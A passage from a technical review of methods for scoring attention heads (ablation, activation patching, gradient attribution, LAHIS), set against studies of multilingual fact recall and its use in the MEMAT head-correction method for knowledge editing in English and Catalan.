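McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern on CounterFact prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model. For most prompts and layers, removing a whole attention layer did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone should cause. In one case, after they removed the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, put the compensation in that study at about 70%, which leaves an important component's effect smaller but usually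 still visible. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads in several families of models, but the amount varied too much from token to token for a fixed factor to correct.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "backup" components compensate all along, rather than staying idle until another component fails. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false, and gradually weakened the one or two neurons that accounted for most of the verdict. Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the weakening. Most of the 68 were already counteracting the neurons in the normal run, so removing the neurons' signal merely reduced this opposition.

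If the same holds for edited facts, later components always cancel 0.6 of head B's 0.9, so ablation measures B's importance correctly and direct attribution overstates it. Those components would also cancel part of any correction added to B. If the backup is instead idle in the normal run, B's full 0.9 reaches the prediction, and ablation understates B's importance.

The ablation ranking also changes with language. A ranks first in English, but in the Catalan rows B has no backup, and removing it has a larger effect than removing A. An English ranking alone would not show the fall in A's effect from 1.2 in English to 0.3 in Catalan, which helps to explain why the edit fails in Catalan.

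### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one head's output with its output from another run of the model:

patch(h) = D(normal run) − D(run with the other output inserted)

Activation patching takes one run per head and prompt, as ablation does, plus a run to record the outputs to insert. Unlike ablation, it lets the researcher control what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Inserting outputs from an Italian version of the prompt shows which components handle the language, while inserting outputs from "The Louvre is in" shows which handle the landmark.

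An edited model allows an unusually clean comparison because the same prompt can be run through the model before and after the edit. Replacing a head's output in the edited model with its output in the original removes only what the edit changed at that head. Heads below the edited layers would score exactly zero, since their outputs are the same in both models.

One can also insert a head's output from the English prompt, where the edit worked, into the Catalan run. If the model then ranks *Roma* above *París*, that head's output was enough to complete the transfer. But the inserted output also carries information about English, so a control should insert the same head's output from the unedited model on the English prompt.

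The heads the method finds depend on whether it disrupts a head's output in a working run or restores it in a failing run. When two heads can each support the answer alone, disrupting one has no effect, but restoring one does. When the answer needs both, disrupting either has an effect, but restoring only one does not. Restoring is therefore better for a head with a backup, such as B in English.

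Patching's main weakness is that its results depend on the second run. Zhang and Nanda repeated ROME's causal tracing, once with random noise and once with the subject replaced by another, such as the Eiffel Tower by the Colosseum. With noise, the effect of the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, at two to five times the effect with replacement, which showed no clear peak there. They suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any it normally processes, though they do not claim that results from noise are illusory.

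### The gradient approximation

For larger models or longer texts, separate runs for every head can cost too much. The alternative is to estimate the effect of removing a head from the effect of turning it down very slightly. Multiply each head's output by a number m, which is 1 in the normal run and 0 when the head is off. If the loss changed along a straight line between these two values, its slope at m = 1 would give the whole change:

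L(m = 0) − L(m = 1) ≈ −∂L/∂m

Backpropagation computes this slope for all heads at once, so each prompt needs only one forward and one backward pass, however many heads the model has. Attribution patching, the corresponding estimate for patching, multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two outputs.

The estimate fails when the loss does not change linearly. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways it can miss an important component. The attention softmax may be saturated, so that a small change has almost no effect while a large one would. Positive and negative effects may also cancel in the gradient. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the later parts of the network respond. On factual prompts in five models, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was between 42% and 69% of the range of true effects.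 In another task, one GPT-2 head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate.

Their fix adds a second-order term to account for curvature. It works much better on some tasks than on others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5% on a task about names, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual prompts.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) had more success with facts in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They noticed that the gradient's estimate of a head's effect tends to be wrong in a similar way on every prompt of a task, so they measured some heads exactly on a few prompts and used the errors to correct the average estimates for other prompts. This reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but it did not reliably improve the identification of the ten most important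 heads, which matters more for choosing where to intervene. On a different task, the correction increased the error by 52% in one of the models.

Self-repair also affects gradient estimates. Gradients pass through the later layers, so they include any compensation that grows in proportion to the head's output, as Ahmad and colleagues describe, but they miss a backup that responds only when a head is almost completely off. For head B in English, the gradient estimate would be near 0.3 if the compensation is proportional and near 0.9 if it comes from such a backup, so comparing the estimate with exact ablation would help show which kind is present.

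### LAHIS: scoring heads for a language

*Focusing on Language* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient approximation to find the heads that matter for a particular language. Its method, Language Attention Head Importance Scores (LAHIS), estimates how much turning off a head would raise the loss on ordinary text in that language. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token.

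Exact ablation of Aya-23-8B, one of their three models, would take 1,024 passes over the text, one for each head. LAHIS instead attaches a "soft mask" to the model, a matrix with one entry m for each head, which multiplies that head's output. The mask is soft because its entries can take intermediate values as well as 0 and 1. A first-order Taylor expansion, the same straight-line estimate as before, gives the effect of reducing an entry from m to 0 as −m ∂L/∂m. The score for head *h* in language *c* is

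LAHIS(h, c) = average over texts x in c of |m ∂L(x)/∂m| · 1[∂L(x)/∂m < 0]

The last factor is 1 when the gradient is negative and 0 otherwise. A negative gradient means scaling down the head's output would raise the loss, so the score counts only the texts on which the head appears to help. One forward and one backward pass over several hundred thousand tokens of Wikipedia scores every head for one language.

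Because of the negative-gradient condition, LAHIS does not estimate the average effect of ablation. Suppose removing a head would raise the loss by 1 on half of the texts and lower it by 1 on the other half. The average effect is zero, but the score is 0.5. The score also depends on how one divides the corpus into texts. If the whole corpus counted as a single text, the opposing gradients would cancel before the condition applied.

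Liu and colleagues tested the scores by switching off the top 2% of heads for each language (about 20 heads in Aya-23-8B), excluding heads that scored highly in every language. As a control, they switched off the same number of random heads. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower values are better. In all 27 combinations of model and language, switching off the selected heads raised perplexity more than switching off random ones. The table shows the language with the largest relative increase in each model, and English, which had the smallest in all three.

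| Model | Language | Intact | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Aya-23-8B | English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 |
| Mistral-7B | Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |
| Mistral-7B | English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 |

For Chinese in Aya-23-8B, removing the selected heads raised the loss by about 0.49 per token, and removing random heads raised it by about 0.03. This comparison may somewhat overstate how well the scores identify important heads, because high-scoring heads lie mostly in the lower layers, while the random heads could come from any layer. But location cannot explain why removing one language's heads hurt that language the most in almost every case.

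Some heads had high scores in every language. To find these language-general heads, Liu and colleagues took the top 4% of heads for each language in Aya-23-8B and the top 19% in Llama-3.2-3B, then kept those on every list. This left about 1% of all heads in Aya and 5% in Llama. If the Llama rankings for its ten languages were unrelated, essentially no head would be on all ten lists.

They switched these heads off and asked the models to summarise news articles, scoring each summary by its similarity to a reference. Aya's average score fell from 78.5 to 66.2, while switching off random heads instead gave 77.7. Llama's fell from 66.3 to 49.6, compared with 66.8 for random heads. (The paper's text gives Llama's average drop as 19.2 points, but its table implies 16.7.) In Hindi, though, Aya's score fell by only 1.7 points. They left Mistral out of this test because it tended to write its summaries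 in English.

A high LAHIS score shows that a head is important for a language, but not that it is important for a particular fact. Most tokens in a Wikipedia page, such as articles, prepositions and word endings, are unrelated to the object of any one fact. A head could score highly for Catalan, which Liu and colleagues did not test, by helping the model make adjectives agree with nouns. Switching that head off would make Catalan text less predictable, but it might lower the model's scores for *Roma* and *París* equally and leave the margin between them unchanged.

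### Evidence from translation

Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) had earlier studied whether different languages rely on different heads in a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English (*Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*). They first ranked heads by properties of their attention weights, such as how strongly each head concentrates on one token. The important heads were much the same for all five language pairs.

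They also ranked heads by removal. Starting with the full model, they tried removing each head in turn, permanently removed the one that hurt translation quality least, and repeated the process with the remaining heads. This accounts for compensation between heads better than removing each one separately, but it is very slow. Ranking the 96 self-attention heads in the part of the model that reads the source sentence takes 4,656 rounds of translating and scoring a set of sentences for each language pair. About 30% of the heads could be removed with little loss of quality. A few heads were specific to certain language pairs. Removing one of them slightly improved translation from Korean but lowered quality for the other languages by up to 0.5 points on BLEU, a standard translation score.

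LAHIS found much more specialisation. One possible reason is that the translation model always produced English, whereas the LAHIS tests required each model to predict text in the language being tested. Heads that help to produce a particular language would show up only in the LAHIS tests.

Gradients later made much larger comparisons possible. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) studied words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence, such as a pronoun whose gender depends on an earlier noun. It looked for heads that would improve the translation if they attended more to the relevant word. Testing this directly means forcing each head's attention towards that word and measuring accuracy again. For most of the phenomena, the researchers used gradients to choose the most promising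 3% of the combinations of head and word relation, and tested only those. This cut the computation by more than 96% and allowed the study to cover 50 cases across four models and four language directions.

Two of their results bear directly on edited facts. First, the quality of a gradient ranking depends heavily on the loss. In one test on EuroLLM 1.7B, they scored how well each ranking placed the useful combinations near the top, with 1 being perfect. The ranking from the ordinary loss, which uses only the probability of the correct word, scored 0.005, while the ranking from a loss that compares the correct word with the wrong alternatives scored 0.54. Second, gradients on individual examples were erratic and sometimes changed sign as the researchers varied a head's attention, but the averages over a whole dataset were much more regular.

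Maka and colleagues got different answers about whether languages share heads, depending on how they measured it. For gendered pronouns, the heads that attended most to the relevant words overlapped considerably between language directions, but the heads that improved accuracy when forced to attend to those words overlapped much less.

### Scoring heads for a fact

LAHIS can be adapted to edited facts by changing its loss. The simplest version would run the edited model on prompts in the ranking language and use the negative log probability of the new object as the loss, ignoring every other token. The translation results suggest that this would work badly, since a head could score well by making any city more likely. The margin avoids this, and gives the score

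fact score(h) = average over facts of ∂D/∂m, at m = 1

A positive score estimates how far the margin would fall if the head were turned off. Unlike LAHIS, this version should keep negative values, because a head that favours the old object in Catalan may stop the edit from carrying over. Computing the same score in the unedited model would show which heads matter because of the edit and which always favour one of the two cities.

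Maka and colleagues' best loss would not work with MEMAT's filter. It is zero whenever the model already prefers the correct word, so it would give no gradient on any fact the filter keeps. The plain margin does give a gradient on those facts, and it can also include the facts the filter discards.

### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on the question. The costs below are for one fact in Aguila-7B.

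| Question | Measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads directly raise the new object's score? | Direct logit attribution | 1 run |
| Which heads does the answer depend on? | Mean ablation, averaging over other facts in the same language | 2,273 runs, plus the runs for the average |
| Which heads carry the change made by the edit? | Patching between the original and edited models | 2,274 runs |
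| Which heads deserve an exact test? | Gradient approximation | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |

Direct attribution is least reliable for heads in early layers, because more of the network can alter their output. Ablation and patching are feasible for Aguila-7B with a sample of about 100 facts. For a much larger model, it makes sense to rank all heads by gradient and then test the top few percent exactly.

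Choosing heads to correct, as MEMAT does, calls for a slightly different measure. Removal shows how much a head contributes now, but a correction adds something new, and a head that currently contributes nothing may still be a good place to add it. If z is the head's short output vector at the last token, adding a small vector v changes the margin by approximately ⟨v, ∂D/∂z⟩. MEMAT uses the same correction for every fact, so the useful quantity is the length of the average gradient:

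correction score(h) = ‖average over facts of ∂D/∂z‖

This score is the largest gain in the average margin, per unit of length, that a small correction to the head could bring. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass per fact, far less computation than training a probe for every head. Multiplying the score by the typical length of the head's output allows comparison between heads whose outputs differ greatly in size. The estimate holds only for small corrections, so the final choice of heads should still rest on training corrections for the top-scoring heads and for randomly chosen ones.

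## What the highly ranked heads do

A ranking can show that a head carries information about an edited fact, or that it affects the answer, but not what the head does. The head might store a fact in its own weights, retrieve a fact that other parts of the network supply, or select the language of the answer. This matters for editing because strengthening a head that retrieves "Rome" from the Eiffel Tower's name could make a failing edit work, while strengthening a head that selects Catalan would change only the language of the answer.

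MEMIT changes only MLP weights, so after an edit no head stores the new fact. But some heads may still store the old one and keep raising the score of *París*.

### What each role predicts

Suppose an edited model correctly completes the Catalan prompt about the Eiffel Tower with *Roma*. A researcher can remove a head, or replace its output with what it produces on an English prompt about another landmark, such as "Big Ben is in the city of", where the answer is "London" (*Londres* in Catalan).

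| Role of the head | Effect of removing it | Effect of inserting its output from the Big Ben prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stores facts | Some facts disappear, while others of the same kind survive | The answer shifts towards *Londres* |
| Retrieves facts | Many facts of the same kind become weaker | The answer shifts towards *Londres* |
| Selects the language | The model names the right city in the wrong language | The answer changes from *Roma* to "Rome" |

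Inserting a head's output identifies heads that select the language, but it cannot distinguish heads that store the city from heads that retrieve it, because the output contains the city in both cases. The input is more informative, because a head can retrieve the city only if it is already in the vectors the head reads, while a head that stores the city can produce it from the identity of the landmark.

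If removing a head damages a fact in Catalan but not in English, the result is also ambiguous. The head might store facts for Catalan only, or it might retrieve shared facts only when the prompt is in Catalan.

### How models recall facts in several languages

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) did a similar transplant, but with the whole residual stream at the last token instead of one head's output. They took it from English prompts and inserted it, one layer at a time, into prompts in other languages. They used XGLM (7.5 billion parameters), EuroLLM (9 billion) and mT5-xl (3.7 billion).

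In one test, a vector from the English prompt "France's capital is" was inserted into a Spanish prompt asking for the capital of Germany. At certain layers, the model tended to answer *Berlin*, in English, rather than *Paris*, so the vector already specified the output language but not yet the object. In another test, the vector from the same English prompt was inserted into a Spanish prompt about the official language of France. At middle layers, XGLM and EuroLLM often answered *París*, in Spanish, so the vector specified the relation but not yet the language. These two models therefore determine the relation first, then the language, and then the object.

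The experiment shows that the facts themselves are largely independent of language, since an instruction formed in English works on a subject named in Spanish, but it does not identify individual heads. Fierro and colleagues also found that late MLPs in XGLM and EuroLLM often produce the answer without attention having produced it first, except in English, where attention dominates. Citing the MEMAT paper, they argue that editing methods must target more than early MLPs and attention. Head corrections would therefore miss part of the process in Catalan.

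Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, studied how this process fails. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts in each of six languages. The facts cover ten relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. They used the logit lens to follow the answer through the network. This method applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer to show which words would rank highest if the model stopped there.

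When the model answered correctly, the English answer usually rose first and reached the top around layer 21. The answer in the language of the question overtook it only in the last few layers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves facts through English-centred mechanisms and then translates the result. Activation patching indicated that MLPs in layers 22 to 27 do most of the translating.

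Only 21.3% of the answers were correct. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers but the model failed to convert it. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never reached the top. Lu and colleagues describe these as retrieval failures, but they did not limit the analysis to facts the model could recall when asked in English, so some of these errors probably involve facts the model never learned.

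They then tried to repair each stage with a fixed vector. For translation, they subtracted the average residual stream on recall prompts from the average on prompts that explicitly asked for a translation:

Δ = (average on translation prompts) − (average on recall prompts)

Adding Δ at the last token in layer 21 raised the share of correct English answers that the model converted successfully from 39.56% to 67.74%. The second vector, for retrieval, was the average of the residual stream at the last token over prompts that began with five solved examples. Adding twice this average at layer 3 made attention heads that matter for recall in English more active, and more English answers appeared in the middle layers. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19.04 percentage points, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

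The vectors were the same for every fact and every language, so they could not have supplied the answers. In at least some of the failures, then, the model must have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. This is encouraging for MEMAT, which also adds the same vectors for every fact, although to heads rather than to the residual stream. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and putting five examples in the prompt worked better than the retrieval vector.

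In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) found a similar sequence in LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M. They wrote questions about 2,619 facts in 17 languages, then tested LLaMA2 on 12 of the languages and BLOOM on seven. Both sets included Catalan. In LLaMA2, the correct answers in English and Catalan overlapped by 87%, compared with 62% for English and Chinese. Edits show the same contrast between close and distant languages.

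Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors for pairs of questions in different languages to see what the languages have in common inside the model. Some pairs asked about the same fact, some about different facts with the same relation, and some about different relations. Around layer 9, the vectors for different relations became less alike, while the other pairs stayed similar. From layer 12 in LLaMA2, the vectors for different facts with the same relation also separated. Vectors for the same fact remained similar until layer 28, when the model began to switch to the language of the question. In BLOOM, this switch came at layer 19.

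The shared middle stage does not have to be in English. In LLaMA2, whose training text was about 90% English, the logit lens mostly showed English words there. In BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, it showed a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages written in the Latin alphabet.

Wang and colleagues trace errors to the late switch. When asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, LLaMA2 had the right answer in its middle layers but output The Hague. They replaced the last layers with a separate linear function for each language, fitted to correct answers. Average accuracy rose from 71.47% to 76.08% in LLaMA2 and from 43.24% to 51.67% in BLOOM.

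This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that most errors occur before translation. But Wang and colleagues examined only errors on questions the model answered correctly in English, which excludes facts it never learned. The two studies also used different models, and LLaMA2 was right far more often than Llama-3.2-3B.

A late switch can also fail by producing the wrong language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) traces such errors in Llama3-8B to the last few layers.

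### Missing knowledge or poor access?

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for access in *Bridging the Language Gap*. They studied two-step questions in Qwen2.5-7B, such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris?" The model answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. Using a gradient approximation to patching, they traced the English answer through neurons associated with America and the Italian answer through neurons associated with Canada. When they turned up the America neurons and turned down the Canada neurons for the Italian question, the model answered "Washington".

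That intervention shows that the later steps work in Italian, but not that the model could have found Faris's nationality from the Italian prompt, because turning up the America neurons supplies the nationality directly. The correct English answer is better evidence that the model had learned the nationality.

Seven of the ten most important heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Four unrelated rankings of the model's 784 heads would almost never share even one head in their top tens. Removing the top 40 heads reduced accuracy on the test questions from 87% to nearly zero, while removing random heads had little effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that these heads route information to knowledge shared across languages, but sometimes route it wrongly in languages the model handles less well.

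Removing the heads would give the same result if they stored the facts. This is a real possibility for Qwen, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that Qwen models store facts more in attention than in MLPs. But the overlap between languages makes it unlikely that each language has its own set of fact-storing heads.

To test a repair, Sun and colleagues trained only the weights of the top 40 heads on 2,000 Japanese questions. Average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.34% to 18.64%, and every language improved. Training the whole model the same way left the average at 15.17%. But training the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised the average to 17.58%, about two thirds of the gain from the top 40. Most of the benefit seems to come from training a small number of heads, rather than from choosing the right ones. Before the repair, the model answered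 only 23.02% of the test questions correctly even in English, so poor access to facts in other languages cannot be the whole problem.

### Heads for retrieval and heads for language

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, looked for heads that retrieve information from a long text. They hid a sentence in the text and asked the model about it. A head counted as a retrieval head if, often enough, it attended most strongly to a word in the text as the model wrote that word. They then put the text in one language and asked for the answer in another. A head counted as a retrieval-transition head if it attended to a word in the text while the model wrote that word's translation.

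Many retrieval heads worked in all five languages tested, but some appeared in only one:

| Model | Retrieval heads found in all five languages | Found in only one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 45.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi3.5-3B | 41.5% | 25.9% |

The strongest retrieval-transition heads mostly differed from the strongest retrieval heads. In Qwen, the two top-15 lists shared two heads each in English, German and Swahili, six in Chinese and none in Afrikaans. The transition heads were concentrated in the middle layers, while many retrieval heads were nearer the end.

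Patel and colleagues then disabled 25 heads at a time and gave the models maths problems in four languages. Llama's average accuracy was 60.7% with all heads working, 52.0% with random heads disabled, 38.9% with retrieval heads disabled and 6.7% with retrieval-transition heads disabled. Disabling the retrieval-transition heads cut accuracy in English from 73.2% to 3.6%. That drop should have been small if these heads only chose the output language, so they must do something more general.

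The errors support the same conclusion. When Patel and colleagues disabled transition heads in Qwen, many wrong answers became repetitive or meaningless. On a set of German exam questions, this happened in 64% of the failures they classified, compared with 13% when they disabled retrieval heads. Such failures differ from correct answers given in the wrong language. These tests also supply the needed information in the prompt or let the model work it out, so they provide little evidence about which heads recall facts from training.

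Translation provides clearer evidence of heads that select a language. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave models several example translations, then spoiled the examples in one of two ways. Mixing the languages of the examples revealed the heads that identify the output language, while pairing sentences with unrelated ones in the correct language revealed the heads that preserve meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, only about 23% of the top language heads were also among the top meaning heads. Disabling the language heads stopped models from translating into the requested language. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of each kind made a model translate without instructions almost as well as with them.

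*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work in Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both images and text. When the model is asked about a picture, one set of heads reads the picture and retrieves the same concept whatever language the question is in. A few late heads identify that language and pass this information to the final MLPs, which produce the word. This fits with Lu and colleagues' finding that late MLPs translate, and suggests how heads can control the language without translating. However, the answers in these experiments came from images, not stored facts.

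*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026) reports that some heads are specific to English and others to Hindi. Naufil disabled each of the 384 heads in the last 12 layers of a compressed version of Aya-23-8B, one at a time, and tested the model on 500 reading questions in English and the same 500 in Hindi. GPT-3.5 judged the answers. Naufil classified the other heads as shared between the two languages or as "miscellaneous", meaning they affected neither.

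The sample is too small to support this classification, which seems to count any change in the score. If disabling a head changes 20 verdicts in each language, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, a language's score will stay the same about 18% of the time. Among 384 such heads, none with a preference for either language, about 56 would change only the English score, 56 only the Hindi score, and 12 neither. Naufil lists 31 English-specific heads and 12 miscellaneous ones. Some heads may really be language-specific, but finding them would require repeating the test on new questions. Naufil acknowledges that a larger sample might reveal effects for the miscellaneous heads. Since every answer is in the passage, even a truly Hindi-specific head would not be evidence that the model stores a fact for Hindi.

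### Facts known in only one language

Models can fail to share facts between languages. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained models with about two million parameters on invented facts about people, such as their birthplaces. Some facts appeared in two artificial languages and others in only one. The models recalled over 99% of facts in the language in which they had learned them, but between 40% and 100% in the other.

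The difference depended on whether the model represented the same fact similarly in both languages. A score for this similarity correlated with cross-lingual accuracy at 0.97. Models tended to develop separate representations when the languages were easy to tell apart and when the language helped predict the answer, as it would if Spanish texts mentioned Spanish cities more often. One model transferred birth years perfectly but not cities.

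Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, used real text to test whether facts transfer between languages. They continued training an English model on Persian text, after removing every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 facts. They then tested the model with questions that each offered five plausible answers. Accuracy in Persian was 46.6% with the full text and 32.4% without those sentences. It was 47.2% when they instead removed a similar amount of unrelated text, so the loss of the facts caused the drop. Before any training on Persian, the model scored 26.0%, so little knowledge had transferred from English.

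Facts about well-known subjects transferred better. Of the general facts that the model answered correctly in English, it also answered 41.5% correctly in Persian. For facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in English text, the figure was only 25.0%. Persian has a different script from English, and the model had only 572 million parameters, so transfer to Catalan in a larger model may be much better. *ECLeKTic* (2025), a benchmark of facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia, tests the same kind of transfer in existing models. Oji and colleagues cite its finding that even the leading models of the time struggled.

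These results rule out the view that languages share every fact and differ only in access. But they concern the whole model and don't locate a fact for one language in a particular head. The studies of heads better support the idea that heads retrieve information and signal the output language, often for several languages. How much languages share important heads also depends on training. *PolyFact* (2026) reports that after OLMo-2-7B was fine-tuned for consistent recall across languages, the overlap between important heads for German and French, as measured by LAHIS, rose from 25% to 90%.

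### Diagnosing a failed edit

A failed edit in Catalan could have any of these causes, and none of the recall studies classifies edited facts by cause. For the Eiffel Tower, one could do so as follows:

1. Ask the question in English. If the model does not prefer "Rome" to "Paris", the edit itself has failed.
2. Ask in Catalan and record the scores of "Rome", "Paris", *Roma* and *París*. If "Rome" ranks first, the model has retrieved the new fact but chosen the wrong language. A test that compares only *Roma* with *París* would miss this.
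3. If another city wins, use the logit lens at the last token. If "Rome" or *Roma* ranks first in the middle layers and then falls, the late layers have lost the answer.
4. If neither word rises, take the vector at the last token of the tower's name in the English run, just above the edited layers, and insert it at the last token of the name in the Catalan run. If *Roma* now wins, the edit was missing from the Catalan name. If it does not, the likely problem is retrieval.

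The fourth step needs a control that inserts the same vector from the unedited model, which should not produce *Roma*. The third step is less reliable in models such as BLOOM, whose middle layers are harder to read as words, so failing to find "Rome" there does not prove that retrieval failed.

Fierro and colleagues' method can check a suspected retrieval failure. For example, one can copy the residual stream at the last token of a Catalan prompt about Big Ben, from a layer where it specifies the relation but not yet London, into the Eiffel Tower prompt at the same layer. If the answer becomes *Roma*, the edited fact was available, but the original prompt's residual stream had not specified the relation properly.

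| Failure | Could a head correction repair it? |
|---|---|
| Fact missing in Catalan | Probably not. Inserting the fact again under its Catalan name is more promising. |
| Failed retrieval | Yes, if it strengthens heads that read the subject or the relation. |
| Answer lost in the late layers | Perhaps, if heads give the late MLPs too weak a signal about the language. If the MLPs translate badly, they need the repair. |
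| Wrong output language | Yes, if it acts on the heads that signal the language. |

A missing fact is the hardest case to correct because MEMAT adds the same correction for every subject. One vector cannot supply both "Rome" as the Eiffel Tower's location and "piano" as Toko Yasuda's instrument. When the problem is the output language, a fixed correction towards Catalan could also turn English answers into Catalan. Lu and colleagues' translation vector avoids this by strengthening translation into whatever language the question uses.

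Toko Yasuda's name is the same in English and Catalan, so an edit attached to it in English cannot be missing in Catalan. "Piano" is also the same word in both languages, so the model cannot give it in the wrong one. If the edit works in English but not in Catalan, the most likely cause is failed retrieval, which a head correction has a reasonable chance of fixing.

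## Correcting the selected heads

Once MEMAT has ranked the heads, it learns one correction vector for each of the top K. MEMIT's changes to the MLPs stay in place, and training adjusts only the new vectors. A correction ω has the same length as the head's output z, and MEMAT adds it before the output matrix, so the head now contributes

(z + ω) W_O

MEMIT searches for a separate vector δ for each fact, while MEMAT trains one set of corrections on all the facts together. Tamayo and colleagues use Adam, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. To save memory, they add up the gradients from several batches of facts before each step. Training appears to include every fact, even those that the ranking step filtered out.

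### The three terms of the loss

For each fact, the loss is the sum of three terms:

- size = (λ_ω / K) Σ (‖ω‖ / ‖z‖)², summed over the K selected heads
- prediction = −(1/R) Σ log P̃(new object | random prefix + prompt), summed over R prefixes
- drift = KL( P̃(next word | "subject is a") ‖ P(next word | "subject is a") )

P stands for the probabilities of the model after MEMIT, and P̃ for those of the same model with the corrections added.

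The size term keeps each correction small compared with the head's normal output by penalizing the squared ratio of their lengths. If a head's output has length 5 and its correction has length 1, the ratio is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. The same correction to a head whose output has length 0.5 would give 4, a hundred times as much. The term therefore allows larger corrections to heads with larger outputs. The constant λ_ω sets the strength of the penalty.

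The prediction term falls as the new object becomes more probable. As in MEMIT, the method puts random text before the prompt so that the result doesn't depend on one context. If "piano" has a probability of 60% after one prefix and 40% after another, the term is (−ln 0.6 − ln 0.4) / 2 ≈ 0.71. For each prefix, the slope with respect to the new object's score is −(1 − p), where p is the object's probability. The slope is 18 times as steep at p = 10% as at p = 95%, so training the corrections concentrates on facts whose new object is still improbable.

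The drift term limits how much the corrections change the model's other predictions about the subject. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If the corrections raised one word after "Toko Yasuda is a" from 1% to 20% and lowered all the others in proportion, the divergence would be about 0.43. To offset this, they would have to raise the probability of "piano" after the edited prompt from about 39% to 60%.

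The drift term gives only narrow protection. It compares the corrected model with the model after MEMIT, not with the original, so it does not address damage that MEMIT has already done. It also covers only one form of prompt about the edited subjects. The loss does not measure whether the model still says that John Lennon plays the guitar, whether ordinary text remains fluent, or whether the edit still works in the insertion language when the ranking language is different.

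### Which tokens receive the correction

The MEMAT paper adds the vector in two different places. The loss adds it to the head's output at the last token. The formula for the corrected model adds it to the head's whole output, which has one row per token, so every position receives it.

If the correction applies only to the last token, the model processes "Toko Yasuda" exactly as it did after MEMIT, and the correction can affect only how the final "the" uses the result. If it applies to every token, it also acts on the name. A corrected head below the layers that MEMIT edits would then alter the keys those layers receive, although MEMIT calculated its weight changes for the original keys. Training could adapt to this, but the correction would no longer affect only the last stage of recall.

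The choice also affects how to store the result. A vector added at every position can become a permanent part of the layer, whereas a vector added only at the last token needs extra code to find that position each time the model predicts a word.

### How many heads, and at what cost

Tamayo and colleagues tried 8, 16, 32 and 48 heads on 1,000 facts, in all four pairings of English and Catalan. About 16 heads worked best on most of their metrics.

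Because the size term is divided by K, a correction of a given relative size is penalized a third as much with 48 heads as with 16. Unless λ_ω was adjusted to compensate, the larger sets in this search also had weaker limits on each vector, which may account for some of the difference between the sets.

The number of learned values follows from the length of a head's output. Falcon-7B, from which Aguila-7B derives, uses vectors of 4,544 numbers and divides them among 71 heads, which gives 4,544 / 71 = 64 numbers per head. Sixteen corrections therefore contain

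16 × 64 = 1,024

values, or about one for each fact. By comparison, the W_out matrix of a single layer has about 83 million weights.

Training 16 corrections took 25 minutes on a GPU, while inserting the same 1,000 facts with MEMIT took 3 hours, so the corrections add about 14% to the GPU time. The probes add some work too, but Tamayo and colleagues ran them on CPUs. The GPUs were AMD Radeon Instinct MI50 cards with 32 GB of memory each, so the method doesn't require the newest hardware.

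### Why the corrections cannot store the facts

MEMAT adds the same vectors whatever the question. In a layer with corrected heads, the attention output becomes

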